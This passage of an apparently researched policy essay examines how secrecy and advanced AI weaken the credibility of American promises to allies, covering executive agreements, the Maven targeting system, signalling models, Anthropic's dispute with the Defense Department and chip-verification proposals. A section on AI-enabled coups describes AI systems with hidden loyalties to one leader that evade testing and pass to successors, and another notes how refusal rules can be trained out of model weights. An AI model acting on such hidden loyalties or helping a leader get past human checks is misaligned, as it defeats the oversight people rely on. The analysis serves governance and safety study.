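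Less than two months later, President Richard Nixon began making private promises to South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, to persuade him to accept a peace agreement that left North Vietnamese troops in the South. A White House list at the Ford Library (1975) contains six letters to Thieu between October and December 1972. According to the State Department's *Paris Negotiations Collapse, October 24–December 13, 1972*, the American ambassador hand-delivered a November letter classified Secret. In early January, Nixon promised Thieu continued aid and wrote that the United States would "respond with full force" if North Vietnam violated the settlement (*Letter from Richard Nixon to Nguyen Van Thieu*, 1973). South Vietnam signed later that month.

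That summer Congress banned spending on combat in or over Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia after 15 August 1973. When North Vietnam launched its final offensive in 1975, President Gerald Ford could not legally respond with force, and Saigon fell on 30 April.

Congress learned of the letters only as South Vietnam was collapsing. In April 1975, Senator Henry Jackson said there had been secret agreements. Time's *Seeking the Last Exit from Viet Nam* reports that Ford's press secretary admitted private letters existed but insisted that Nixon had promised nothing privately that he had not also said publicly. Senior senators asked to see the texts, and a White House list from June, also at the Ford Library, shows that two of their requests were still unanswered. A former South Vietnamese minister had already released two of the letters to reporters.

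Nixon had publicly warned that he would react to violations, so the White House had a point. But a public warning to an enemy leaves more room for retreat than a written assurance to an ally that the United States will respond with full force. The administration had not sent the letters to Congress under the new law, and it could argue that a president's letter was not an agreement.

Secrecy hurt South Vietnam in a different way than it hurt Britain. Congress might have accepted the atomic partnership with Britain if Roosevelt or Truman had explained it, but it would almost certainly have refused to promise a return to war in Vietnam. If Nixon had asked Congress, Thieu would have learned before signing that the promise had no support. Thieu could read American newspapers and knew that Congress was tired of the war, but he apparently gave more weight to the president's word.

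The reporting law did not work well even for ordinary agreements. For their 2020 paper *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements*, the law professors Oona Hathaway, Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith used a freedom of information lawsuit to obtain the memoranda that the State Department sent to Congress with each agreement. They found that reporting was incomplete, that the government published only some of the agreements, and that officials often cited legal authority too vague or too weak to support what they had signed. Congress had seldom objected, which suggests that a duty to report does little if legislators do not read the reports. Congress tightened the rules in a law that took effect in 2023. These failures mean that a partner's agreement, even one with no secrets in it, may be unknown to the legislators who would have to fund or defend it.

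### The double black box

Officials who use AI to reach a secret decision may not fully understand the decision themselves. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, the law professor Ashley Deeks describes this as one black box inside another. Classification keeps outsiders from seeing what the government does, and even the AI system's users can't see how it works. American agencies already use such systems, for instance to search drone footage for possible targets.

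Deeks argues that this makes it harder for overseers to judge whether a tool was used lawfully, whether its recommendation was sound and who is responsible for an error. In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book on the subject, Patel (2025) writes that government lawyers may be unable to trace the data that trained a system, especially if a contractor trained it. Legislators may not know why a weapon failed, how much it did without human direction, or whether AI produced an important intelligence report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. Patel adds that existing notice rules assume a separate, identifiable action, such as a covert operation, whereas AI that helps to run a battle may operate continuously.

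A strike on a school early in the 2026 war with Iran illustrates the problem. Newsweek reported in November 2026, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the Maven targeting system had helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Officials told the press that old intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI were to blame. The Pentagon investigated but had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

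Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. So the company that built the model could not supply the explanation the Pentagon was withholding. In Pozen's terms, the inquiry is a shallow secret, because the public knows it exists and can demand its release. An AI error that nobody outside the military connected with a visible disaster would be a much deeper secret.

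Deeks thinks allies can also provide a check. They see some of the tools the American military uses, and the United States needs their bases, intelligence and cooperation. This is plausible for an ally that fights alongside American forces. The check would be weaker for a tool aimed at the ally, because American officials would have good reason to keep it out of joint operations.

### When secrecy helps cooperation

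Secrecy also makes some promises possible. In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that governments often withhold evidence that others are breaking international rules because they fear exposing their sources. International bodies that can keep such evidence secret partly solve this problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, became better at handling secret intelligence in the 1990s, so governments could give it information they would never have published. Weaker states benefit when this information helps inspectors catch a state that is breaking nuclear rules.

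Presidents may also keep a secret promise they could not have made in public. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President John Kennedy privately assured the Soviet Union that American missiles would leave Turkey. Bargaining openly over an ally's defences would have lost him support at home and in NATO. The missiles were gone by April 1963. Voters could not have punished Kennedy for breaking a promise they had never heard of, but the Soviet government could see whether the missiles were still there. If they were, it could have revealed the promise or put missiles back in Cuba.

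This suggests that a secret promise can hold when the partner can see whether it is being kept and can itself punish a breach. Britain was in a similar position during the war. Its officials sat on the joint committee, where the Americans obtained their formal consent in July 1945 before bombing Japan. After the war, the United States needed Britain less, and the arrangement soon failed. The Turkish case is less reassuring for allies in one respect, because Kennedy's government hid the bargain from Turkey, the weaker partner whose missiles it was giving up.

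Another reply is that secrecy can be temporary. The political scientist Michael Colaresi argues in *Democracy Declassified* (2014) that democracies can keep secrets during a crisis and still hold leaders responsible if strong institutions reveal the facts later. These institutions include legislative committees with access to classified files, freedom of information laws and a free press. Leaders who expect a later investigation have reason to behave well now, and citizens have more reason to trust them with secrets. Colaresi found that democracies with strong oversight of this kind did better in international disputes than those without it. This is evidence that delayed oversight need not weaken a state, but it does not show that such oversight protects foreign partners.

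Delay also makes the punishment matter less to a leader. Suppose that exposure is still 80 per cent likely but comes years later, and that the leader discounts the loss by 10 per cent for each year of delay. The expected loss starts at 8, falls below the gain of 5 after about four and a half years, and is 2.8 after ten. A president can be elected to only two four-year terms, so an inquiry a decade later mainly damages a former president's reputation. In 1975, after Presidents Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson had all died, a Senate committee exposed CIA plots, largely from the early 1960s, to kill foreign leaders.

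### Leaks, lawyers and inspectors since 2025

Goldsmith, one of the three professors who studied executive agreements, ran the Office of Legal Counsel in 2003 and 2004 and withdrew some of its opinions on interrogation and surveillance. His earlier book, *Power and Constraint* (2012), draws on that experience to argue that presidents after the attacks of September 2001 faced more scrutiny than their critics believed. Reporters published secrets, lawyers worked throughout the military and the CIA, inspectors general investigated their own agencies, and advocacy groups used what they learned in court.

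The CIA's secret prisons are a good example. The agency's own inspector general criticised its interrogations in a classified report in 2004, and The Washington Post revealed in November 2005 that some of the prisons were in eastern Europe. President George W. Bush moved the remaining prisoners to Guantánamo Bay in September 2006. The checks changed the policy, but only about four years after it started. Voters knew very little about the programme when they re-elected Bush in 2004, and no senior official faced prosecution.

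It also depended on officials who could object without losing their jobs, and this protection has weakened since January 2025. In his first week back in office, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including those at the Defense and State Departments, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and reasons the law requires. A judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors, reasoning that Trump could give notice and dismiss them again. Patel describes sweeping cuts to the staff and budgets of other oversight offices.

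The administration also left government lawyers with less power to refuse a president, though they can still warn him privately. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top military lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and moved to replace the Navy's. The same month, Trump ordered executive branch employees to follow the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of the law. This published order contains a rule similar to one in the secret opinions that Whitehouse described in 2007. That opinion held that the Justice Department was bound by the president's legal decisions, an idea Whitehouse called feverish.

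Leaks have continued, but with heavier consequences. In June 2025 reporters obtained an early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency that the American strike on Iran had set back the country's nuclear programme by only a few months, contradicting Trump's claim to have destroyed it. The White House said it would share less classified information with Congress, and in August Hegseth dismissed the agency's director. The restrictions on Pentagon reporters followed that autumn.

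Some inspectors have continued to investigate powerful officials. In March 2025 Hegseth sent details of a coming attack in Yemen to a group chat that mistakenly included a journalist. That December the Pentagon's inspector general reported that Hegseth had broken department rules and could have endangered American pilots. The report became public while Hegseth was still in office, as Goldsmith's theory would predict, but Trump stood by him.

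## What changes when the government controls decisive AI

In the earlier example, the promise stopped being credible because secrecy made punishment unlikely, while the gain from a breach stayed at 5. Advanced AI could make that gain much larger. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might convince other countries that it would not abuse such an advantage, and why several of the usual ways of doing so would probably fail.

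### Whether decisive AI is possible

Decisive AI would give a state what Patell and Guest call a decisive strategic advantage, which extends "across all levers of power". The advantage might come from new weapons, devastating cyber-attacks or unusually skilful influence operations abroad. A small lead might also grow into a large one, because AI systems help build their successors.

Patell and Guest cite analysts who doubt that any state could get this far, including a group at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, as well as Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani. The main obstacle is nuclear retaliation. A state has a decisive advantage over a nuclear power only if it can reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it would accept. It would have to find and destroy nearly all the other side's submarines and mobile missiles at once, then intercept whatever survived. Even a defence that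 stopped 99 per cent of 200 warheads would let two through.

This obstacle protects Russia and China much more than it protects American allies. Denmark, Japan and Canada have no nuclear weapons, so the United States could break into their networks or dictate terms to their governments without fearing nuclear retaliation from them. Their main protection has been that the United States would lose bases, markets and cooperation by coercing them. Even if the doubters are right that AI won't give the United States a decisive advantage over rivals such as China, it could still make the United States need those things less, which would leave allies less protected.

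### Why costly gestures prove little

Patell and Guest argue that decisive AI would worsen the power shift problem, because a penalty that looks ruinous today may be trivial to a country whose economy AI has made many times larger. They argue that it would also worsen the type shift problem. No official has ever held as much power as decisive AI would give, so outsiders have no record of how such power changes a leader's intentions and may assume the worst.

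A government that wants others to trust its intentions often gives something up to prove them. Patell and Guest test this with a model in which State A is about to acquire decisive AI. A is either restrained, meaning it would gain nothing by dominating State B, or aggressive. Only A knows which. A sends a signal, and B then decides whether to start a preventive war. If B does not attack, A gets the AI and chooses whether to use it against B.

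Suppose, with invented numbers, that the war would cost A 10, and that an aggressive A would gain 50 from domination. A could offer a sunk cost, which it pays at once and never recovers. A restrained A would pay up to 10 to avoid the war, but an aggressive A would pay up to 60, because it would also gain the 50. So an aggressive A would match any payment a restrained A was willing to make, and B would learn nothing from it.

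Instalment costs, such as the upkeep of a base abroad, also fail to make a promise of restraint credible, because a state pays them whether or not it later keeps the promise. Allies that take new American spending on their defence as proof of future restraint may therefore be mistaken. Spending from before anyone expected decisive AI is better evidence, since governments then did not have this reason to feign restraint, but it is evidence of earlier governments' intentions, which the current one may not share.

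Tying hands works better in the model because the state suffers the penalty only if it breaks its promise. If the penalty is at least 50, even an aggressive A will keep its word, so B does not need to know which kind of government it faces. But Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary audience costs could be that large, since voters may welcome the gains and a dominant state would need other countries' trust less. Some cost would probably remain, since a government might prefer to lead the world by invention rather than rule it by force.

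They also calculate how much risk B can accept that A's intentions will change. B should refrain from war only if the chance that a restrained A turns aggressive is no greater than the harm that war would do to B divided by the harm that domination would do to B. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, B can accept a risk of up to 10 per cent. If each presidential term brought a 5 per cent chance of an aggressive government, the risk would reach 14 per cent after three terms.

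Patell and Guest present a change of intentions as a problem for tied hands too. In their model, however, a penalty larger than an aggressive government's gain from breaking the promise would restrain that government whenever it took office. A change of intentions is dangerous mainly when the promise depends on goodwill, or when a new government values domination more than the designers of the penalty expected. A partner worried about future presidents should therefore look for limits that would restrain even a president who wanted to break the promise.

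Reassuring other governments may be easier in reality than in the model. They may doubt that decisive AI is possible, that the United States will get it, or that it would use it against them. They may also expect to catch up later. Patell and Guest think modest reassurance could therefore be enough to prevent a war, even if it would not satisfy a government that was certain the United States would get decisive AI and use it against them.

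### What carries over to allies

Patell and Guest write about adversaries, and they use "restraint" to mean a promise not to threaten another country's survival. That promise would be too narrow for allies such as Denmark or Japan, because the United States could take Greenland or dictate Japanese trade policy without ending either country's existence. An assurance for allies would have to cover ordinary coercion, which is harder to define than a threat to survival and easier for a government to deny.

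Allies that distrust the United States are also more likely to take precautions than to attack it. The rule for tolerable risk still applies, with the losses from precautions in place of the losses from war. Suppose a country would lose 100 units of welfare if the United States coerced it. If it could fully protect itself by giving up 5 units, it should do so once it thought the chance of coercion was above 5 per cent. If its only protection were a war in which it would lose 50 units, it should wait until the chance was above 50 per cent. Allies should therefore react to much weaker suspicions than adversaries do.

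But Washington also has less to fear from its allies' reaction. A preventive war might destroy American data centres, whereas a European payments system would not stop an American company from training a model. The United States therefore gains less from reassuring allies than from reassuring a nuclear-armed rival, and may offer them less.

### When punishment is no longer enough

Suppose that decisive AI raises g, the gain from a breach, from 5 to 50 and changes nothing else in the inequality. The expected punishment of 8 would no longer deter the government. To deter it through punishment alone, the punishment c would have to rise from 10 to 62.5, or to 250 if secrecy cut q to 0.2. If the punishment cannot grow that much, deterrence requires lowering r, the chance that a breach gets past the checks.

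| Situation | Gain from a breach | Expected punishment | Highest r at which the promise holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before decisive AI | 5 | 8 | 1 (no veto needed) |
| Decisive AI, open government | 50 | 8 | 0.16 |
| Decisive AI, secret breach | 50 | 2 | 0.04 |
| Decisive AI, secret breach, punishment halved | 50 | 1 | 0.02 |

The last row allows for partners that can no longer do much harm to a country that has stopped needing them.

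An r of 0.16 means the checks stop at least 84 attempts in every 100, and an r of 0.04 means they stop 96. In the earlier examples, r was 0.125 with three independent bodies, which would be low enough in the open but not in secret. When one disciplined party controlled all three, r was 0.5, and when a president could act first, it was 0.99.

Courts alone would struggle to meet the standard. In the earlier example, r was only 0.2 even with immediate rulings. If courts had a 90 per cent chance of ruling against a breach, they could meet the standard only by ruling before the government had secured about 7 per cent of the gain. A state that can keep its position indefinitely may secure nearly all of the gain before any judge hears the case.

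With decisive AI, credible restraint therefore depends less on punishment and more on vetoes and incapacity. A government is incapable of breaking a promise if it lacks the means to do so, or if somebody else controls them. One example is Fearon's rising state that gives away some of its strength. Either protection has to be in place before the government gains its advantage, because it would have little reason to accept new limits afterward.

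### The officials a president needs

Some vetoes over a president's orders have no basis in law. The orders pass through thousands of people, who can delay them, question them or tell others about them. In the last weeks of Richard Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on unusual White House orders.

Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that AI could remove this kind of obstacle. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked on national security at the Justice Department, thinks much of civil servants' independence has come from the difficulty of managing millions of employees. AI systems throughout the executive branch could apply the president's preferences to each decision. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on dismissals strengthened the president's legal control over agencies, and AI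 could help the president exercise that control in practice.

Rozenshtein reports that the military's Maven system lets 20 people do work that used to take 2,000. If each insider has a 1 per cent chance of exposing a breach, as in the earlier example, that reduction would cut the chance of exposure from near certainty to 18 per cent. There are also far fewer people who could refuse to take part, so r rises while q falls.

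Rozenshtein describes four other ways AI could strengthen a president. AI-enabled attacks could justify permanent emergency powers. Automated surveillance could let the government enforce every rule instead of choosing which cases to pursue. Personalised messages could drown out the government's critics. Secret military systems could be too opaque and fast for anyone to oversee, a problem Deeks calls a double black box. Foreign partners have most to fear from the emergency powers and the secret systems, because presidents have used emergency laws against other countries' trade and can run operations abroad without a new law.

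The lecture probably overstates how readily judges defer in emergencies. In October 2025 Rozenshtein cited Trump's tariffs as an example of emergency power, and four months later the Supreme Court struck them down. But importers had months to bring that case, while a cyber operation can be over in less than a second. Rozenshtein also thinks the tools available now or in the next few years are enough for all five changes. If so, a president could weaken the checks well before decisive AI existed, and they might be gone by the time partners most needed them.

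Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider a more extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Even dictators have needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. A leader whose AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials might not face such a refusal. Davidson and colleagues worry that these systems could be openly loyal to one leader, or could have a hidden loyalty that testers miss and that the systems pass on to their successors. They also worry that a small group could keep the most powerful capabilities for itself.

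No such coup has happened, and the argument assumes that AI could replace people in most of the roles that matter. For a foreign partner, a coup would be the worst form of the type shift problem, because the laws and elections behind the promise would no longer restrain anyone. A president could also seriously harm a partner without a coup, by using the same AI systems to bypass a few reluctant officials.

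AI could also strengthen oversight. A congressional committee with a small staff could use it to review the thousands of agreements and spending records that legislators now seldom read. AI systems can keep complete logs of the orders they receive, and developers could train them to refuse unlawful orders. Unlike an inspector general, such a system would have no career to protect. But the executive branch still decides which classified files a committee receives, and whoever controls a system's training can change what it refuses. AI would help overseers most if they had their own access to the records and a say in how the government's systems behave.

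### How fast the checks work

AI may also improve faster than institutions can respond. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the length grows about tenfold in a year. METR measures length by how long a task takes a skilled person, and counts tasks that a model completes half the time.

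The tariff case took roughly a year to reach a Supreme Court decision. Denmark's agreement over Greenland took about ten months from the height of the crisis to ratification, enough time for the length of tasks AI can complete to grow almost sevenfold. A partner could begin negotiating limits on one generation of AI and ratify them when a much stronger one was in use, so the shift in power would have happened during the negotiations.

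The comparison is rough. METR's tasks are mostly software work, and a tenfold increase in their length does not make a country ten times as powerful. Governments are also slow to adopt new technology. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the Defense Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support classified projects. Judges can also suspend a policy within weeks, before they rule on it. Delay is most harmful where the government already has the system and can use it in secret.

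### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

If decisive AI is possible, a company will probably have it before the government does. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many of their employees no longer believed the companies could safely release the strongest models. So a foreign government cannot judge American capabilities from the products on sale. But a president who wanted to use a company's model against a partner would have to get it from the company, which might refuse.

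A dispute over Anthropic's Claude models tested this in 2026. The department had used Claude since 2024 under terms that forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

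At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military supply chain, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, while Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The department then formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

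Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures within weeks, and on 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. A senior official had told Anthropic the day after completing the designation that the two sides were very close to a new contract.

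The federal appeals court in Washington was more deferential. In April it declined to suspend the other designation. At the hearing in May, two of the judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September those two judges formed the majority that upheld the designation, two to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that they accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation.

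On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The first decision took six and a half months, even on an accelerated schedule. At the pace METR measured, the length of tasks AI can complete would have grown about three and a half times in that period.

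The dispute shows that a company can publicly refuse a president and find judges willing to protect it from punishment. Retired military officers, former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic. But no judge ordered the department to accept Anthropic's limits. Lin stressed that the department remained free to choose another supplier, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not stop the government from using another company's AI for the same purpose.

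Competition therefore makes companies a weak veto. Each additional institution whose consent a president needs lowers r, but each additional company that could supply him raises it, because he needs only one to agree. If four companies have suitable models and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is 94 per cent. If only one company had decisive AI, it could refuse more effectively, but the government would have a stronger reason to compel it.

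The limits also offered foreign partners very little. One protected Americans from surveillance, and the terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used Claude, so it might never have known if the department had secretly broken them.

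Refusal was expensive too. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if they took full effect. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises Anthropic's warning that the appeals ruling leaves other companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon. Less wealthy suppliers may prefer not to risk that punishment. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that a national security directive in June required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology.

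The democratic objection to a corporate veto is serious. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in the Washington case, argues that people accountable to voters should decide how the country fights, and that a company embedded in military systems should not be able to block lawful operations. Anthropic's executives are unelected, and they owe a foreign partner no more loyalty than a president does. But the objection is strongest when Congress and the courts can judge whether an operation is lawful. If they do not know about the operation, the supplier may be the only one to refuse the president.

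The case also showed a problem with relying on AI to help overseers, which is that an executive agency may control the tools legislators and judges use to check the executive. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, agreed to supply Claude to Congress and the courts as well as to federal agencies. After Trump's order, it was among the agencies that cut ties with Anthropic.

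### Allied access to frontier models

The government has shown that it can also control which countries use American AI. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model to selected organisations so they could fix weaknesses in their software before attackers found them. In early June, after weeks of negotiation, the company offered the EU access. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred anyone who was not an American national from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered security specialists in allied countries and foreign employees of American companies.

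Anthropic responded by suspending both models for all users. According to Fortune (2026), it warned that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". On 26 June the department let a list of organisations use Mythos 5. All of them were American, according to Chatham House, but the permission also covered their foreign employees, according to the text quoted by Tech Policy Press. On 30 June the department lifted the remaining restrictions, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day.

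Access was thus a performance promise, and the executive could withdraw access and restore it within three weeks without a vote in Congress or a court ruling. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit. The EU said in early July that it was still negotiating for access to Mythos and was using an OpenAI cybersecurity model in the meantime. European officials and other allies were frustrated by their new dependence on decisions in Washington, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

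The government had a reasonable security argument for excluding partners, since a model that finds weaknesses for defenders can also find them for attackers. But g falls if European governments can use a strong model to repair their own networks, because the United States then has less to gain from attacking those networks, and it rises if only Americans have the model. Access over the internet protects a partner less than a copy of the model would, because the partner can lose access when a dispute begins.

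G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced AI. A senior official of the United Arab Emirates told Axios that these partners should help set the controls rather than have them imposed. A vote on withdrawing access would give partners a real veto, but if the Commerce Department could change the list of partners alone, they would have only a more formal version of what the EU lost in June.

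Some governments are trying to depend less on American models, but they usually need American chips to do it. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), published a rule, effective that day, to stop foreign data centres from giving restricted countries remote access to advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also requires licences to export such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. Although Thailand is an American treaty ally, a Thai company now needs Washington's permission to import these chips to train its own model.

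## Measures that could make American restraint on AI more credible

Licences, lists of trusted partners and company contracts all let the United States make the final decision. A partner that wants more protection needs to know what else could limit a government with decisive AI, who could remove that limit, and whether anyone outside Washington would notice its removal. Patell and Guest propose measures ranging from new rules on informing Congress to weapons that cannot attack first. They expect no single measure to be enough and suggest combining several. But they were writing about rivals, so some of their proposals suit allies poorly.

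### Secrecy and war powers

Weapons developed with powerful AI would probably fall under special access programmes. The Pentagon calls such a programme "waived" when only the senior members of a few committees may see its full details. Patell and Guest suggest denying waived status to anything derived from AI. More legislators would then know about each weapon, which would raise q, the chance that others expose and punish a breach. If each informed legislator has a 1 per cent chance of exposing a breach, informing 100 legislators instead of a dozen would raise the chance of exposure from about 11 per cent to 63 per cent.

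A later secretary could quietly reverse a change in department policy, so a change to the statute would be much stronger. Even then, a Danish official could read the law but not check that the Pentagon obeyed it. The United States would also risk more leaks. Patell and Guest add that announcing such a rule might alarm rivals by suggesting that the weapons were close.

Congress could also tighten the law on covert action. It could replace the phrase "in a timely fashion" with a fixed number of days, and bar presidents from keeping the full intelligence committees uninformed for more than 180 days. It could also require notice to the armed services and foreign affairs committees when an operation might amount to a use of force. Undoing these changes would take another law, although a president might claim a constitutional right to ignore them. The changes would raise q but barely lower r, the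 chance that a breach gets past the checks, because Congress would still have no power to refuse an operation.

Patell and Guest also want the president to consult Congress before a first strike, meaning an attack, nuclear or not, designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. Such a requirement is difficult to draft. The War Powers Consultation Act, a 2014 bill that never passed, covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted more than a week or that the president expected to last that long. That definition would not cover an attack in which an AI system disabled another country's power grid and military communications in an afternoon without any soldier taking part. A law could instead define a first strike by its effects, such as disabling another state's government or defences.

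Requiring consent from Congress would restrain the president more than requiring consultation, which would let members object in advance but leave the president free to go ahead. In the earlier examples, requiring approval from both chambers cut r from 0.99 to 0.25, which is still above the 0.16 needed with decisive AI. If the rule covered only first strikes, the president could still respond immediately to an attack on Estonia, so it would not weaken the promise to defend allies.

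A first-strike law, though, addresses the wrong danger for allies. Denmark has little to retaliate with, so an American operation to seize Greenland might not count as a first strike. The bill that senators introduced in January 2026 fits this case better because it would specifically deny funds for seizing an ally's territory.

A president could take some steps without new legislation, such as appointing officials with long records of respecting other countries' sovereignty or adopting a policy against striking first. These steps are easy to take, but the next president could replace the officials and drop the policy, perhaps in secret. They are evidence of only one administration's intentions, so they do little to address the type shift problem.

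### Bills before Congress

Congress is already considering laws on the most capable AI models, mainly for domestic reasons. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, it would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final order after 90 unless the secretary made a new finding. Congress would receive a copy of the order, and the developer could challenge it in federal court in Washington. The largest developers would also have to give licensed outside assessors access to their unredacted records.

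These checks would limit the executive's power over companies but do much less for a foreign partner, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful federal activity". If a president ordered a lawful cyber operation against an ally, nobody could use the act to stop the model that carried it out. The act might not have prevented the June ban on foreign users of Anthropic's models either. It would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but the Commerce Department used export controls in June and could cite a reason other than catastrophic risk.

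In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, another supporter, Scott Peters, called the act a targeted bill with uniform safety standards. The act may help partners mainly indirectly, because assessors who gained experience with companies' confidential records could later help check promises made to other countries.

Three bills on chip exports were much closer to passing in early December 2026. The main one, Republican senator Jim Banks's AI OVERWATCH Act, went into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's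 was the last approval needed to attach all three to the defence bill, and that the text could appear within days.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell class to China for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. This power would probably be weak, because under the Supreme Court's 1983 decision Congress would have to pass a measure that the president could veto. It is also meant to stop a president from selling too much to a rival, whereas allies worry more that Washington will refuse to sell to them.

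The other two bills would give Washington more power over its allies. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad, so the American government would know more about what its partners own. The MATCH Act would restrict how the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron sell and service chipmaking machines, and give partner governments 150 days to bring their own export controls into line. If partners ask for more congressional control over AI exports, Congress may therefore use that control against them.

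### Limits built into models and chips

A model specification is a document that sets out how a developer's AI should behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding a rule that the AI respect other countries' sovereignty, as the United States has already promised to do in the United Nations Charter. A model that followed the rule would refuse to help plan an attack on a peaceful neighbour, as a reluctant general might, and its refusal would lower r.

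But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can cheaply train it to stop refusing, so a government that had a copy could soon remove the rule. The rule would also be hard to write. Threatening Denmark with tariffs over Greenland does not cross any border, and a model strict enough to refuse to help with that might also refuse to help plan sanctions against Russia.

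Verification is harder still, because a partner would have to confirm that every powerful model it knew about followed the rule and that no others existed. The second check might require monitoring large data centres across the United States. A model that followed the rule might still invent a technology that people could use to break the rule, or help build a successor without it. Patell and Guest consider making each model pass the rule on to its successors, but they warn that this could make dangerous AI harder to correct and lock in bad principles as easily as good ones.

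Chips may be easier to check. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes adding a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip that could let others verify what the chip has done and will do. The processor might also enforce limits on the capabilities of AI systems run on the chip. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop.

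The country that designs the processor could hide a weakness in it. Some people suspect that the US National Security Agency did this with an encryption standard called Dual_EC_DRBG. Aarne and Petrie suggest, as one solution, giving every chip two processors, one from each of two blocs that distrust each other. The chip would lock if the processors' outputs differed.

They also propose placing inspectors in factories and examining a random sample of finished devices in detail. If inspectors examine one device in every thousand, they have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one compromised device when there are 1,000 of them, but only about a 10 per cent chance when there are 100. Sampling could therefore help to catch a government that needed many altered chips to train a model secretly, but it would do little against one that only wanted to copy a finished model out of the system, because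 a single altered device might be enough for that.

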